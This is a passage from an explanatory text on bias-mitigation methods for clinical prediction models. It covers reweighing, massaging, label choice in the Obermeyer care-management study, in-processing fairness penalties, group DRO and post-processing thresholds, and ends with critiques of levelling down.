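In the weighted data, the illness rate is 15% in both groups. During training, the algorithm multiplies the error on each record by its weight, so an error on an ill patient in B counts twice as much as the same error on an ill patient in A. Reweighing doesn't change the labels. AIF360, a fairness software toolkit, includes a function for reweighing.

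### Resampling and synthetic records

Some training algorithms cannot use weights, but developers can get a similar effect by resampling, which copies some records and drops others. In the uniform version, the developer draws 150 ill and 850 healthy patients at random from each group. Group B has only 100 ill patients, so some of them appear more than once.

Preferential sampling copies and drops borderline records instead of random ones, on the theory that discrimination mostly affects close decisions. A preliminary model scores every patient. If the developer believes the data understate illness in B, the method copies the 50 lowest-scoring ill patients in B and drops the 50 highest-scoring healthy ones. In A, it drops the 50 lowest-scoring ill patients and copies the 50 highest-scoring healthy ones.

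Copies can lead a model to memorise a few patients. Synthetic records are meant to reduce this risk. The best-known method, SMOTE, picks an ill patient, finds another ill patient with similar values and creates a new record at a random point between them. From patients aged 60 and 70 with haemoglobin levels of 100 and 90, it might create one aged 65 with a level of 95. Such records fill in the space between known patients, but they cannot show how the disease looks in a kind of patient whom nobody recorded. (For text, developers can add copies of each document with the person's sex or race changed.)

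### Massaging

Massaging changes the labels themselves. The number of labels to change in each group is the gap in base rates multiplied by the two group sizes and divided by the total:

0.10 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 50

A preliminary model again ranks the patients. The developer changes the labels of the 50 highest-scoring healthy patients in B to ill, and the labels of the 50 lowest-scoring ill patients in A to healthy. Both groups then have 150 patients labelled ill.

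If the original labels were correct, 100 of the 2,000 are now wrong, and choosing different patients to relabel would not lower that number. Kamiran and Calders proved that removing a gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions, while keeping the total number of positive decisions the same, lowers a perfect classifier's accuracy by at least twice the product of the two groups' shares of the population and the gap. Here that is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 10, or 5 percentage points.

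The loss of accuracy can look smaller with an imperfect model. On the census data, a decision tree predicted a high income 16.5 percentage points more often for men than for women. Preferential sampling cut this gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 84.3%. Massaging and preferential sampling generally gave a better trade-off than reweighing and uniform sampling. But accuracy was measured against the original labels, so if those labels were biased, correcting the bias would lower a model's measured accuracy.

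### Whether the recorded difference is real

All these methods assume that the outcome should be equally common in both groups. Kamiran and Calders give a medical example where this is reasonable. Several researchers survey patients in different regions, and one researcher records anxiety more readily than the others. Patients in that researcher's region then appear more anxious in the data, even though the difference comes from the researcher. Equalising the recorded rates removes this artefact, provided that anxiety is actually about equally common in every region.

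If the difference is real, reweighing makes the predictions wrong in both groups. The average predicted risk becomes 15% in each, which is too low for A and too high for B. If the model has the group as an input, reweighing multiplies a patient's predicted odds of illness by the weight for ill patients in their group divided by the weight for healthy ones. A patient whose true risk is 40% would get a prediction of 32% in group A and 51% in group B. The model would no longer be calibrated, so a doctor with a fixed treatment threshold would undertreat group A and overtreat group B.

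In insurance or lending, the law may require a company to ignore a real difference between groups. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could not charge women less than men, although men had more traffic accidents. Debiasing methods from these fields are suited to ignoring such differences. But a clinician usually must act on a patient's actual risk, so a method that succeeds on credit data can be wrong for a clinical model even when it works as designed.

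Balancing can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose the disease affects 25% of older patients and 5% of younger ones in both groups, and that 75% of group A is older, compared with 25% of group B. Age alone then produces the base rates of 20% and 10%. After reweighing by group, the weighted illness rate among older patients is 19% in A and 35% in B, although the true risk is 25% in both. A model with access to both age and group would learn this false difference, and a clinic that acts when the predicted risk is at least 20% would not act on the older patients in A. A model without any information about group would learn a rate of 23% for all older patients, which is much closer to the true risk.

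Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders recognise this problem in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* and try to remove only the part of a gap that other attributes, such as education, do not explain. Their local methods correct the data separately within each level of the explanatory attribute. In the age example, reweighing within each age band gives every record a weight of 1, correctly leaving the data unchanged. The developer still has to decide what counts as an explanation, and visit frequency is as doubtful a choice here as in path-specific causal fairness.

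### Deleting the protected attribute

The simplest idea is to remove sex or race from the inputs. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees with and without the protected attribute on four datasets and measured the gap in positive predictions between groups.

| Dataset | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.1 points | 9.3 points |
| Census income | 16.5 points | 16.7 points |
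| Communities and crime | 40.1 points | 38.1 points |
| Dutch census | 34.9 points | 17.9 points |

Deleting the protected attribute halved the gap in the Dutch data and did little in the other three datasets. Deletion often fails because other inputs, called proxies, correlate with the attribute. An address can indicate race, and a prostate test in a medical record indicates sex. A developer can also delete the strongest proxies, but they often contain other useful information, so accuracy falls as more are removed.

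A model sometimes needs the attribute to interpret another input. For example, a haemoglobin level of 125 grams per litre is below the usual cut-off for anaemia in men but above the cut-off for non-pregnant women. A model without the patient's sex as an input could not reliably apply the right cut-off. Using race is more contentious because it often stands in for social conditions or unmeasured causes. Several clinical equations no longer include it.

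### Replacing the label

In the best-known case of racial bias in a clinical algorithm, the algorithm did not use race. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial product that selects patients for care management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Optum made the product, according to KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019). At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

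The researchers had the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

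To estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this, the researchers simulated replacing a healthier white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated the swap until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of the patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the label, each patient's health costs for the following year, which the algorithm predicted as a stand-in for health needs. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were. Everyone in the study had insurance, so to explain the gap in spending Obermeyer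 and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust of doctors and unequal treatment by them.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the selected patients |
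|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict patients' health conditions instead of their costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new model was better at identifying ill patients, though worse at identifying expensive ones. Under the original model, doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the programme had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

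The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then developed a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap, since the inputs and training process stayed the same. But the study only tested predictions on existing data, and did not measure whether the new label got more Black patients into programmes or improved their health. The number of recorded conditions is also an imperfect label, because it leaves out undiagnosed illnesses.

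### Why weights cannot repair a wrong label

Reweighing could have made the cost algorithm worse. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so they qualified about 1.6 times as often as white patients. They qualified more often because they were sicker, but still less often than their illnesses warranted. The algorithm would nonetheless have appeared to favour them in a check for demographic parity. Weights that made high costs equally common in both groups would have tended to push Black patients' scores down.

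Reweighing cannot separate correct labels from wrong ones, because a weight depends only on a patient's group and recorded label. Suppose again that 50 ill patients in group B have no recorded diagnosis. Reweighing raises the illness rate in B's training data from 10% to the true rate of 15%, but it also lowers A's from a correct 20% to 15%. The 50 patients still count as healthy, each with a weight of 0.944. If they differ from the diagnosed patients, perhaps because they live far from the clinic, the model learns that people like them are healthy. Massaging might relabel some of them, but it chooses patients using a model trained on the same faulty labels.

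### What has followed

In 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, according to a report listed in the AI Incident Database. The study still influences policy proposals. In January 2026 the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, called for equity audits of health care AI (Digital Health Insights, *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI*, 2026).

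*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a check on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It also warns about inputs that mainly reflect use of health care. For example, one stroke model relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury, which have little to do with strokes but identify people who see doctors often.

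Inputs such as the number of doctor visits are especially harmful when the label is biased. If two patients have the same recorded diagnoses but one rarely sees a doctor, that patient probably has more undiagnosed illness but will probably cost less next year. A model trained to predict costs would give that patient a lower score because of the few visits, even though the patient is probably sicker.

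Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when a developer should leave an input out. Let Y be the true outcome, X the inputs the model keeps and Z the input in question. If error means the average squared error in predicting Y, then for ideal models trained on the proxy label:

error with Z − error without Z ≥ −2 × E[Cov(prediction with Z, Y given X)]

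Suppose that, among patients with the same X, predictions that use Z tend to rise as true illness falls. Then the covariance is negative, the right-hand side is positive, and the model does better without Z. When the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, extra inputs generally help, as developers usually assume.

A test of the idea used a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data, which the original team had released to protect patients' privacy. One model predicted costs from 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic information. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and also more Black patients. Because the experiment removed past costs and demographics together, it doesn't show the effect of removing race alone.

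Applying the rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which the developer lacks. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it in a small group of patients when measuring everyone would cost too much. A small sample may also help a developer choose between existing labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested AEquity, a method based on how readily a model learns each group's data, on the three labels that Obermeyer and colleagues had compared. The paper reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased label. But if all the candidate labels miss the same undiagnosed patients, choosing the best label will not find those patients.

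## Changing how the model is trained

A developer who cannot change the records or the labels can still change what the training algorithm minimises, which is ordinarily the average error. An in-processing method can add a fairness penalty to that error, minimise the error within a limit on unfairness, train the model against a second model that predicts the patient's group, or minimise the error of the worst-off group instead. All four approaches require each patient's group during training but not when the model is in use, so a clinic that does not record it can still use the model.

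### Fairness penalties

Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*, give the general form:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of the model's squared weights) + η × unfairness

The weights are the model's internal numbers. The second term is a standard guard against overfitting, which is when a model learns details of the training records that do not hold for new patients. The third term is the fairness penalty, and η sets how much it counts. At each step, the algorithm calculates the total loss on a batch of records and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

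Small adjustments to the weights only work if the penalty changes smoothly with them. The number of flagged patients does not, because a small change in a score usually leaves the flag unchanged. Developers therefore penalise the gap between the groups' average scores. Averaging over all patients targets demographic parity, and averaging over only ill patients targets equal opportunity. Penalising the gap among healthy patients as well as the gap among ill patients targets equalized odds. But equal averages do not guarantee equal flag rates. If half of group A scores 5% and half scores 25%, while everyone in group B scores 15%, both averages are 15%, yet a threshold of 20% flags half of A and nobody in B. Other penalties, such as the prejudice remover, which uses mutual information, and the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), measure any statistical dependence between score and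 group.

*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared such methods in 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, none of them medical. Raising η generally narrowed the gap, so developers could control the trade-off. HSIC gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy overall, though it did less well on images. Fairness fluctuated more than accuracy during training, so a model's measured fairness can depend on when training stops. Some popular datasets were poor tests. On the German credit data, the gap in flag rates between the sexes was 7.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4.4 across ten runs, so a method could appear to narrow it by chance.

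A penalty can also reduce the gap between groups on the training records but not on new ones. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found this on the COMPAS data about reoffending, especially with few training records. With some penalties, the difference between the training gap and the gap on new data was twice as large as with ordinary training. For demographic parity, their upper limit on this difference is lowest when the groups are the same size. For equalized odds, the limit depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome, such as ill patients in group B.

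Training in batches makes the problem worse. If group B supplies 5% of the records and 10% of its patients are ill, a batch of 64 contains about three patients from B and usually none who is ill. A penalty on the gap in sensitivity then can't be calculated. Laakom and colleagues drew half of every batch from each group. With 2,500 training records, this sampling cut the gap between the sexes in average predictions on new data from 0.098 to 0.008 for HSIC, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for the prejudice remover.

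### Constraints and the reductions method

A penalty makes unfairness costly, but the developer must find out by trial how large a gap remains. A constraint sets the permitted gap in advance. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, state the problem for demographic parity as:

minimise the error rate, subject to |flag rate in group g − overall flag rate| ≤ ε for every group g

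Their method reduces this problem to a series of ordinary training runs in which some errors cost more than others:

1. Set a surcharge for flagging a patient in each group, starting at zero.
2. Train a model to minimise the cost of its errors plus the surcharges.
3. Measure the model's flag rates. Raise the surcharge for a group that it flags too often and lower it for a group that it flags too rarely.
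4. Repeat until further rounds would bring little improvement, and keep all the models.

The method is also called exponentiated gradient because the update in step 3 uses an exponential formula, which puts more weight on the constraints the models violate most. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, an ordinary error has a penalty of 1, and the surcharges have reached +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B.

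| Patient | Cost of flagging | Cost of not flagging | Weight in the next training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Healthy, group A | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Ill, group B | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Healthy, group B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. If the inputs reveal the patient's group, the lowest-cost policy is to flag patients in A above a 60% risk and patients in B above 40%, instead of 50% for both. The constraint in effect creates separate thresholds, which Corbett-Davies and Goel object to when the risk estimates are accurate. Reweighing also changes the weights of records, but it calculates them once from the labels, whereas this method revises them according to the models' predictions.

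For equalized odds, the method uses separate penalties for ill and healthy patients. It cannot enforce calibration or equal positive predictive value, because those criteria group patients by their predictions, and the method requires groups that do not depend on the predictions. This is a serious limitation for clinics where doctors compare a risk score with a fixed threshold. The original method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes, although *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to outcomes with more than two classes.

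The final system picks one of the trained models at random for each prediction, so two identical patients can receive different decisions. A developer who finds this unacceptable can try a grid of penalties instead and keep the single best model. This is practical for two groups, but with four groups the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on data about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. It generally matched or beat reweighing, massaging and a post-processing method. Later results are weaker. When *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on synthetic records generated with privacy protection, exponentiated gradient preserved accuracy but removed only part of the disparity, and the grid version removed almost none.

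The constraint can also hold on the training data but fail on new patients. For most types of model, the guaranteed limit on the violation shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so halving it takes four times as many patients. For equalized odds, the relevant size is again the number of patients with each outcome in each group. *FIFA* (2022) combines the reductions method with a training loss designed for imbalanced data and reports a significant improvement in fairness on new data.

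### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses two models. The predictor estimates the outcome, and the adversary predicts the patient's group from the predictor's output. If the adversary does no better than it could without that output, the output carries no usable information about the group. In Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, each training step adjusts the adversary to reduce its error and then adjusts the predictor's weights against this direction:

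g − (the part of g that lies along h) − α × h

Here g is the direction in which the predictor's error rises fastest, and h is the corresponding direction for the adversary's error. The middle term stops the predictor from reducing its own error in a way that also reduces the adversary's. The last term increases the adversary's error, and α sets how strongly.

The adversary's inputs and training data determine which fairness criterion the method targets. If the adversary is given only the prediction, the method targets demographic parity. If it is also given the true outcome, the method targets equalized odds, because the prediction then helps the adversary only if it contains information about the group that the outcome does not. Training the adversary only on ill patients targets equal opportunity.

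Zhang and colleagues predicted whether people in a census dataset had high incomes and aimed for equalized odds between the sexes. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

| | Without debiasing | With debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, women | 55.1% | 55.4% |
| Sensitivity, men | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate, women | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| False positive rate, men | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The model came close to equalized odds, but it identified only 2 more of the 590 women with high incomes and missed 222 more high-income men. It also wrongly predicted high incomes for 193 more women. In a clinical model, the same changes would make sensitivity more equal almost entirely by lowering it for men, which is known as levelling down.

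Training two models with opposing goals is often unstable. Without special adjustments, Zhang and colleagues' models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They got better results by raising α and shrinking the predictor's steps as training went on. In Han and colleagues' experiments, adversarial debiasing was the exception to the finding that developers can control the trade-off, because its results showed no consistent pattern as the setting changed.

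### Removing group information from representations

The adversary can also act earlier in the model. A neural network turns its inputs into a representation, a list of numbers from which it calculates the prediction. If that list contains no information about the group, no prediction calculated from it can depend on the group. Training a model to produce such a list is called fair representation learning.

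Information about the group can remain in a model's representation even when the adversary fails to predict it. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021), which concerns language data, notes that a separately trained model can generally still recover the group after adversarial removal. A developer should therefore test the finished representation by training a new model to predict the group from it.

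Removing all information about group membership makes some error unavoidable when base rates differ between groups. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on the two groups' combined error. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) restates this limit to show that at least one group's error rate must be half the base-rate gap or more. If the base rates are 20% and 10%, at least one group has an error rate of 5% or more, however good the data.

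Asking for more removes everything useful. Smola and Smola consider a representation that must have the same distribution in both groups overall, and also among ill patients and among healthy ones. Write P₁ for its distribution among the ill and P₀ for its distribution among the healthy. In the screening example, the overall distributions match only if:

0.2 × P₁ + 0.8 × P₀ = 0.1 × P₁ + 0.9 × P₀

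This simplifies to P₁ = P₀, so the representation looks the same for ill and healthy patients and cannot predict the disease.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, make a broader argument about accuracy. They divide the information in an image into features that the disease causes and features that group membership causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the surrounding skin colour. They call data unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label once the disease features are known. The argument then has three steps:

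1. On unbiased training data, a well-trained ordinary model already ignores the group features. Removing group information changes something only if the training data are biased.
2. Removal costs no accuracy only if the group features would not have helped on the test data, which means that the test data are unbiased.
3. If the training and test data have the same distribution, both conditions cannot hold. Removal is either pointless or harmful to accuracy.

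The proof assumes an ideal model with unlimited data and measures accuracy against the recorded labels. If doctors underdiagnose one group in both the training and the test data, some of the accuracy lost through removal is the model's ability to reproduce that underdiagnosis. The proof therefore shows that removal can't improve measured accuracy, but a developer who wants demographic parity for its own sake can still use removal to get it.

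Removing group information from a model can help when the test data differ from the training data, because a link between group and label in the training data may not hold at the new site. Jones and colleagues checked this in 660 training runs on medical images, adding bias to one group's training data and testing on unaltered images. Removal improved accuracy for that group only when the bias affected how the disease looked and group membership was easy to detect from the images. It helped little when the bias was in the disease rates or the labels. When group membership was hard to detect, removal made accuracy substantially worse for both groups, perhaps because the group features were harder to separate from signs of disease. A developer rarely knows in advance which situation applies, and one with an unbiased dataset to check against could train on that instead.

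### Protecting the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, does not require any rates to be equal. It minimises the loss, the training algorithm's measure of error, in whichever group has the highest:

minimise, over all models, the maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g)

Since making results worse for a better-off group does not reduce this maximum, the objective gives no reward for levelling down. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use the following loop:

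1. Start with a weight for each group.
2. Take a record and multiply its group's weight by e^(s × loss), where s is a step size. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that record, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

If two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.6 and 0.3, updating both weights once with s = 1 changes them to 0.57 and 0.43. The weights keep shifting towards the first group until its loss is no longer higher.

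The groups can combine an attribute with an outcome, which makes the method useful against shortcuts. In a set of 162,770 celebrity photographs, only 1,387 showed blond men, so a model could learn to predict hair colour partly from sex. A clinical equivalent would be patients who have a collapsed lung but no chest drain.

The typical failure is overfitting the smallest group. A large neural network can memorise every training record, which brings its loss close to zero in every group, so giving one group more weight has almost no effect. In the photographs, ordinary training and group DRO both reached almost 100% accuracy on the training data but only 41.1% for the worst-off group on new data. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented memorisation by making the standard penalty on large network weights 1,000 times stronger. With this change, group DRO reached 86.7% for the worst-off group, compared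 with 37.8% for ordinary training.

The researchers also compared group DRO with upweighting, which gives every group the same fixed weight. The table shows each method's accuracy on new data after tuning, first on average and then for the worst-off group.

| Task | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
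| Whether one sentence follows from another | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO improved the worst-off group's accuracy on all three tasks but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Upweighting achieved most of that improvement on the two image tasks but slightly lowered the worst-off group's accuracy on the language task. The tuning relied on that group's accuracy in held-out data, so a hospital needs enough patients from the group for tuning as well as training.

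These gains came from tasks where the rare group was predictable once the model stopped using the shortcut. In medicine, a group may have the highest loss because its outcomes are harder to predict from the available inputs, or because its labels are wrong. Group DRO would then keep giving weight to errors that no good model could remove, making predictions worse for other patients. Variants that need no group labels give extra weight to any record with a high loss, and Wan and colleagues warn that this can make the model focus on outliers.

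### The accuracy cost as a frontier

Each value of η or ε produces a model with a certain accuracy and a certain gap between groups. The models that no other model beats on both measures form the fairness-accuracy frontier. A developer can improve both measures until the model reaches the frontier. From there, narrowing the gap means giving up some accuracy.

How much accuracy a model loses in exchange for fairness depends first on the fairness criterion. By the limit that Kamiran and Calders proved, demographic parity would lower a perfect screening model's accuracy by 5 points, whereas equalized odds would not lower it at all. A large loss under one criterion is therefore weak evidence about the loss under another.

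Han and colleagues found trade-offs between fairness and accuracy across their datasets, but Agarwal and colleagues found that most methods could remove much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes that allocate limited resources. They found negligible trade-offs across several policy areas, regardless of the amount of resources or the relative sizes of the groups.

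In the prevention programme with 250 places, for example, equalising sensitivity did not reduce performance, because the clinic could choose differently among candidates at the same risk. Demographic parity, however, gave some places to low-risk people. Fairness reduces performance only slightly when many candidates near the cut-off have similar risks, and more when it requires passing over people at clearly higher risk.

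A weak starting model also makes the loss of accuracy from debiasing seem smaller, because both accuracy and fairness have room to improve. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites research in which collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data improved both together. Such changes improve the best achievable combinations of accuracy and fairness, so a developer should try them before accepting a trade-off.

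When a disease is rare, a model can have high overall accuracy and still miss most cases. If 2% of patients are ill, a model that labels every patient healthy is 98% accurate. Plots of the trade-off between fairness and performance in medicine should therefore show sensitivity or net benefit for each group.

Biased test labels can reverse the result. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and 250 in each group have a certain symptom. In both groups, 200 of these 250 are truly ill, and nobody without the symptom is. The records are correct for A but miss a random half of the ill patients in B, so the records show only 100 as ill.

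| Policy for group B | Errors according to the records | True errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 100 | 200 |
| Flag everyone with the symptom | 150 | 50 |

Ordinary training produces a model that flags patients with the symptom in group A and nobody in group B, because that minimises recorded errors. Equal opportunity requires the model to treat ill patients in both groups alike, and flagging everyone with the symptom does this with the fewest recorded errors. Measured accuracy in B falls from 90% to 85%, while true accuracy rises from 80% to 95%.

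Fairness constraints can sometimes correct for biased training data, a partial exception to the rule that in-processing cannot fix a wrong label it relies on. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) examines when this is possible. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to more kinds of data and bias, provided that the most accurate model on the true data is itself fair and meets certain other conditions.

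The example works because the records miss ill patients at random, which leaves the measured sensitivity in B correct. If the missed patients have different symptoms from the diagnosed ones, equalising recorded sensitivity will not find them. The better policy in this example would fail equalized odds, because the 100 unrecorded patients count as false positives and inflate B's measured false positive rate. A hospital could check whether the constraint reduced or improved accuracy by testing a random sample of patients for the disease, whatever their records show.

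## Changing scores and thresholds after training

A hospital that cannot change its model's data or training can still adjust the scores or flags the model produces. The hospital needs a sample of patients with known outcomes and groups to set up the adjustment. After that, most methods need only each new patient's score and group.

### Separate thresholds for each group

The simplest adjustment is a different threshold for each group. To give every group a sensitivity of 80%, the developer sets each group's threshold at the score that 80% of its ill patients reach. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) shows that separate group thresholds are the most accurate way to meet a broad family of fairness criteria when the risk estimates are correct.

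Patients belong to several groups at once. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, and some would contain too few patients to set a reliable threshold. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) proves that, for several criteria, the best rule determines patients' thresholds from only one adjustable number per group, or 11 in this case.

Reject-option adjustment changes only the uncertain decisions. Suppose a model flags patients for a place on a care programme, the usual threshold is 50%, and the developer treats scores between 40% and 60% as uncertain. Within that band, patients in the disadvantaged group get a place and other patients do not. This is the same as setting a threshold of 40% for the disadvantaged group and 60% for everyone else. In medicine, the developer must first decide whether being flagged is a benefit, because a flag that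 leads to a biopsy helps an ill patient but harms a healthy one.

### The equalized-odds method

Moving a threshold changes sensitivity and the false positive rate together, so one threshold per group usually cannot equalise both, as equalized odds requires. Hardt and colleagues solve this by making some decisions at random. If the model gives only flags, their method chooses two numbers for each group: the share k of its flags to keep and the share n of its unflagged patients to flag at random. For group B in the screening example, the new rates are:

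sensitivity = 0.8 × k + 0.2 × n

false positive rate = 0.089 × k + 0.911 × n

Group A has similar equations. The method finds the values that make both rates equal across the groups with the lowest total loss. Because the loss and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns, this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

Suppose a missed case costs five times as much as a false alarm. The two groups together have 1,700 healthy and 300 ill patients, so the cost to minimise is:

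1,700 × false positive rate + 5 × 300 × (1 − sensitivity)

The model is less informative for group A, which limits the error rates the two groups can share. The pair with the lowest expected loss that both can reach is A's current pair, a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. The method therefore leaves group A's predictions unchanged. In group B, it keeps 96.875% of the flags and randomly flags 12.5% of the unflagged patients.

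| Group B, on average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 77.5 + 2.5 = 80 |
| Well and flagged | 80 | 77.5 + 102.5 = 180 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 31% |

The model now satisfies equalized odds, but group B has 100 more false alarms and no more detected cases. The total cost rises from 540 to 640. If the method had kept all of B's original flags, B's sensitivity could have been 82.4% with the same 180 false alarms. The method drops some of those flags only because B's sensitivity must not exceed A's.

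The result also depends heavily on how missed cases are weighted against false alarms. Flagging nobody and flagging everyone both satisfy equalized odds perfectly. The optimal solution would be to flag nobody if a missed case counted less than about 1.4 times as much as a false alarm, and to flag everyone if it counted more than about 23 times as much.

When the model gives scores, the method can use two thresholds for a group and choose between them at random. Small, Sokol and Manning (2023), in *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds*, object that this ignores differences between scores that fall between the two thresholds. With thresholds of 10% and 30%, patients with scores of 11% and 29% are equally likely to be flagged, while a patient with a score of 31% is always flagged. Equal opportunity, which requires only equal sensitivity, needs no randomness if the scores are fine-grained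 enough.

### Levelling down

Group B was levelled down. Its results got worse, while a healthy patient in group A still has a 20% chance of a needless follow-up.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods are designed in a way that makes results worse for the better-served group. Criteria such as equal sensitivity require the groups' rates to match but don't set the level. Developers then choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, so the best solution usually adds flags in the worse-served group and removes them in the better-served one. Mittelstadt and his co-authors ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits on income and credit data. Both times, the gap closed partly because the better-off group's rate fell, which developers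 would miss if they reported only the size of the gap.

Their main example is an imaginary model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can narrow the gap by flagging more Black patients with borderline scores, until there are too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the only way to close it with this model is to remove flags from white patients, which leaves more of their cancers undiagnosed and helps no Black patients.

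Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down causes needless harm, shows a lack of concern for the people affected and can deepen stigma. They compare it to Jackson, Mississippi, closing its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1971. They also argue that levelling down wastes a chance to address the causes of inequality and that many theories of justice reject it.

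They accept some exceptions, such as taking an unfair advantage away from one group when people compete for something scarce, like funding for college sports. But detecting one patient's cancer doesn't prevent detecting another's, so this exception rarely applies to a model's accuracy. It can apply to the care that follows a flag. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates losses that limited resources make unavoidable from losses that the fairness method adds. In the prevention programme with 250 places, moving places from group C to group D leaves group C worse off but helps group D, so it is not levelling down. In the screening example, the equalized-odds solution raises the number of follow-up appointments from 480 to 580, so it would make a shortage worse.

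Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds on the grounds that a model meeting the criterion can perform only as well as it does for the worst-served group, which gives its owner a reason to collect better data on that group. This argument is persuasive for a bank, which loses money when its predictions are poor. In a hospital, though, better-served patients would bear much of the harm from worse predictions until someone improved the model for the worst-served group.

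Levelling down also occurs outside simulations. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to reduce differences in which groups see certain ads. The system improved results on the settlement's fairness measures but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

### Alternatives to levelling down

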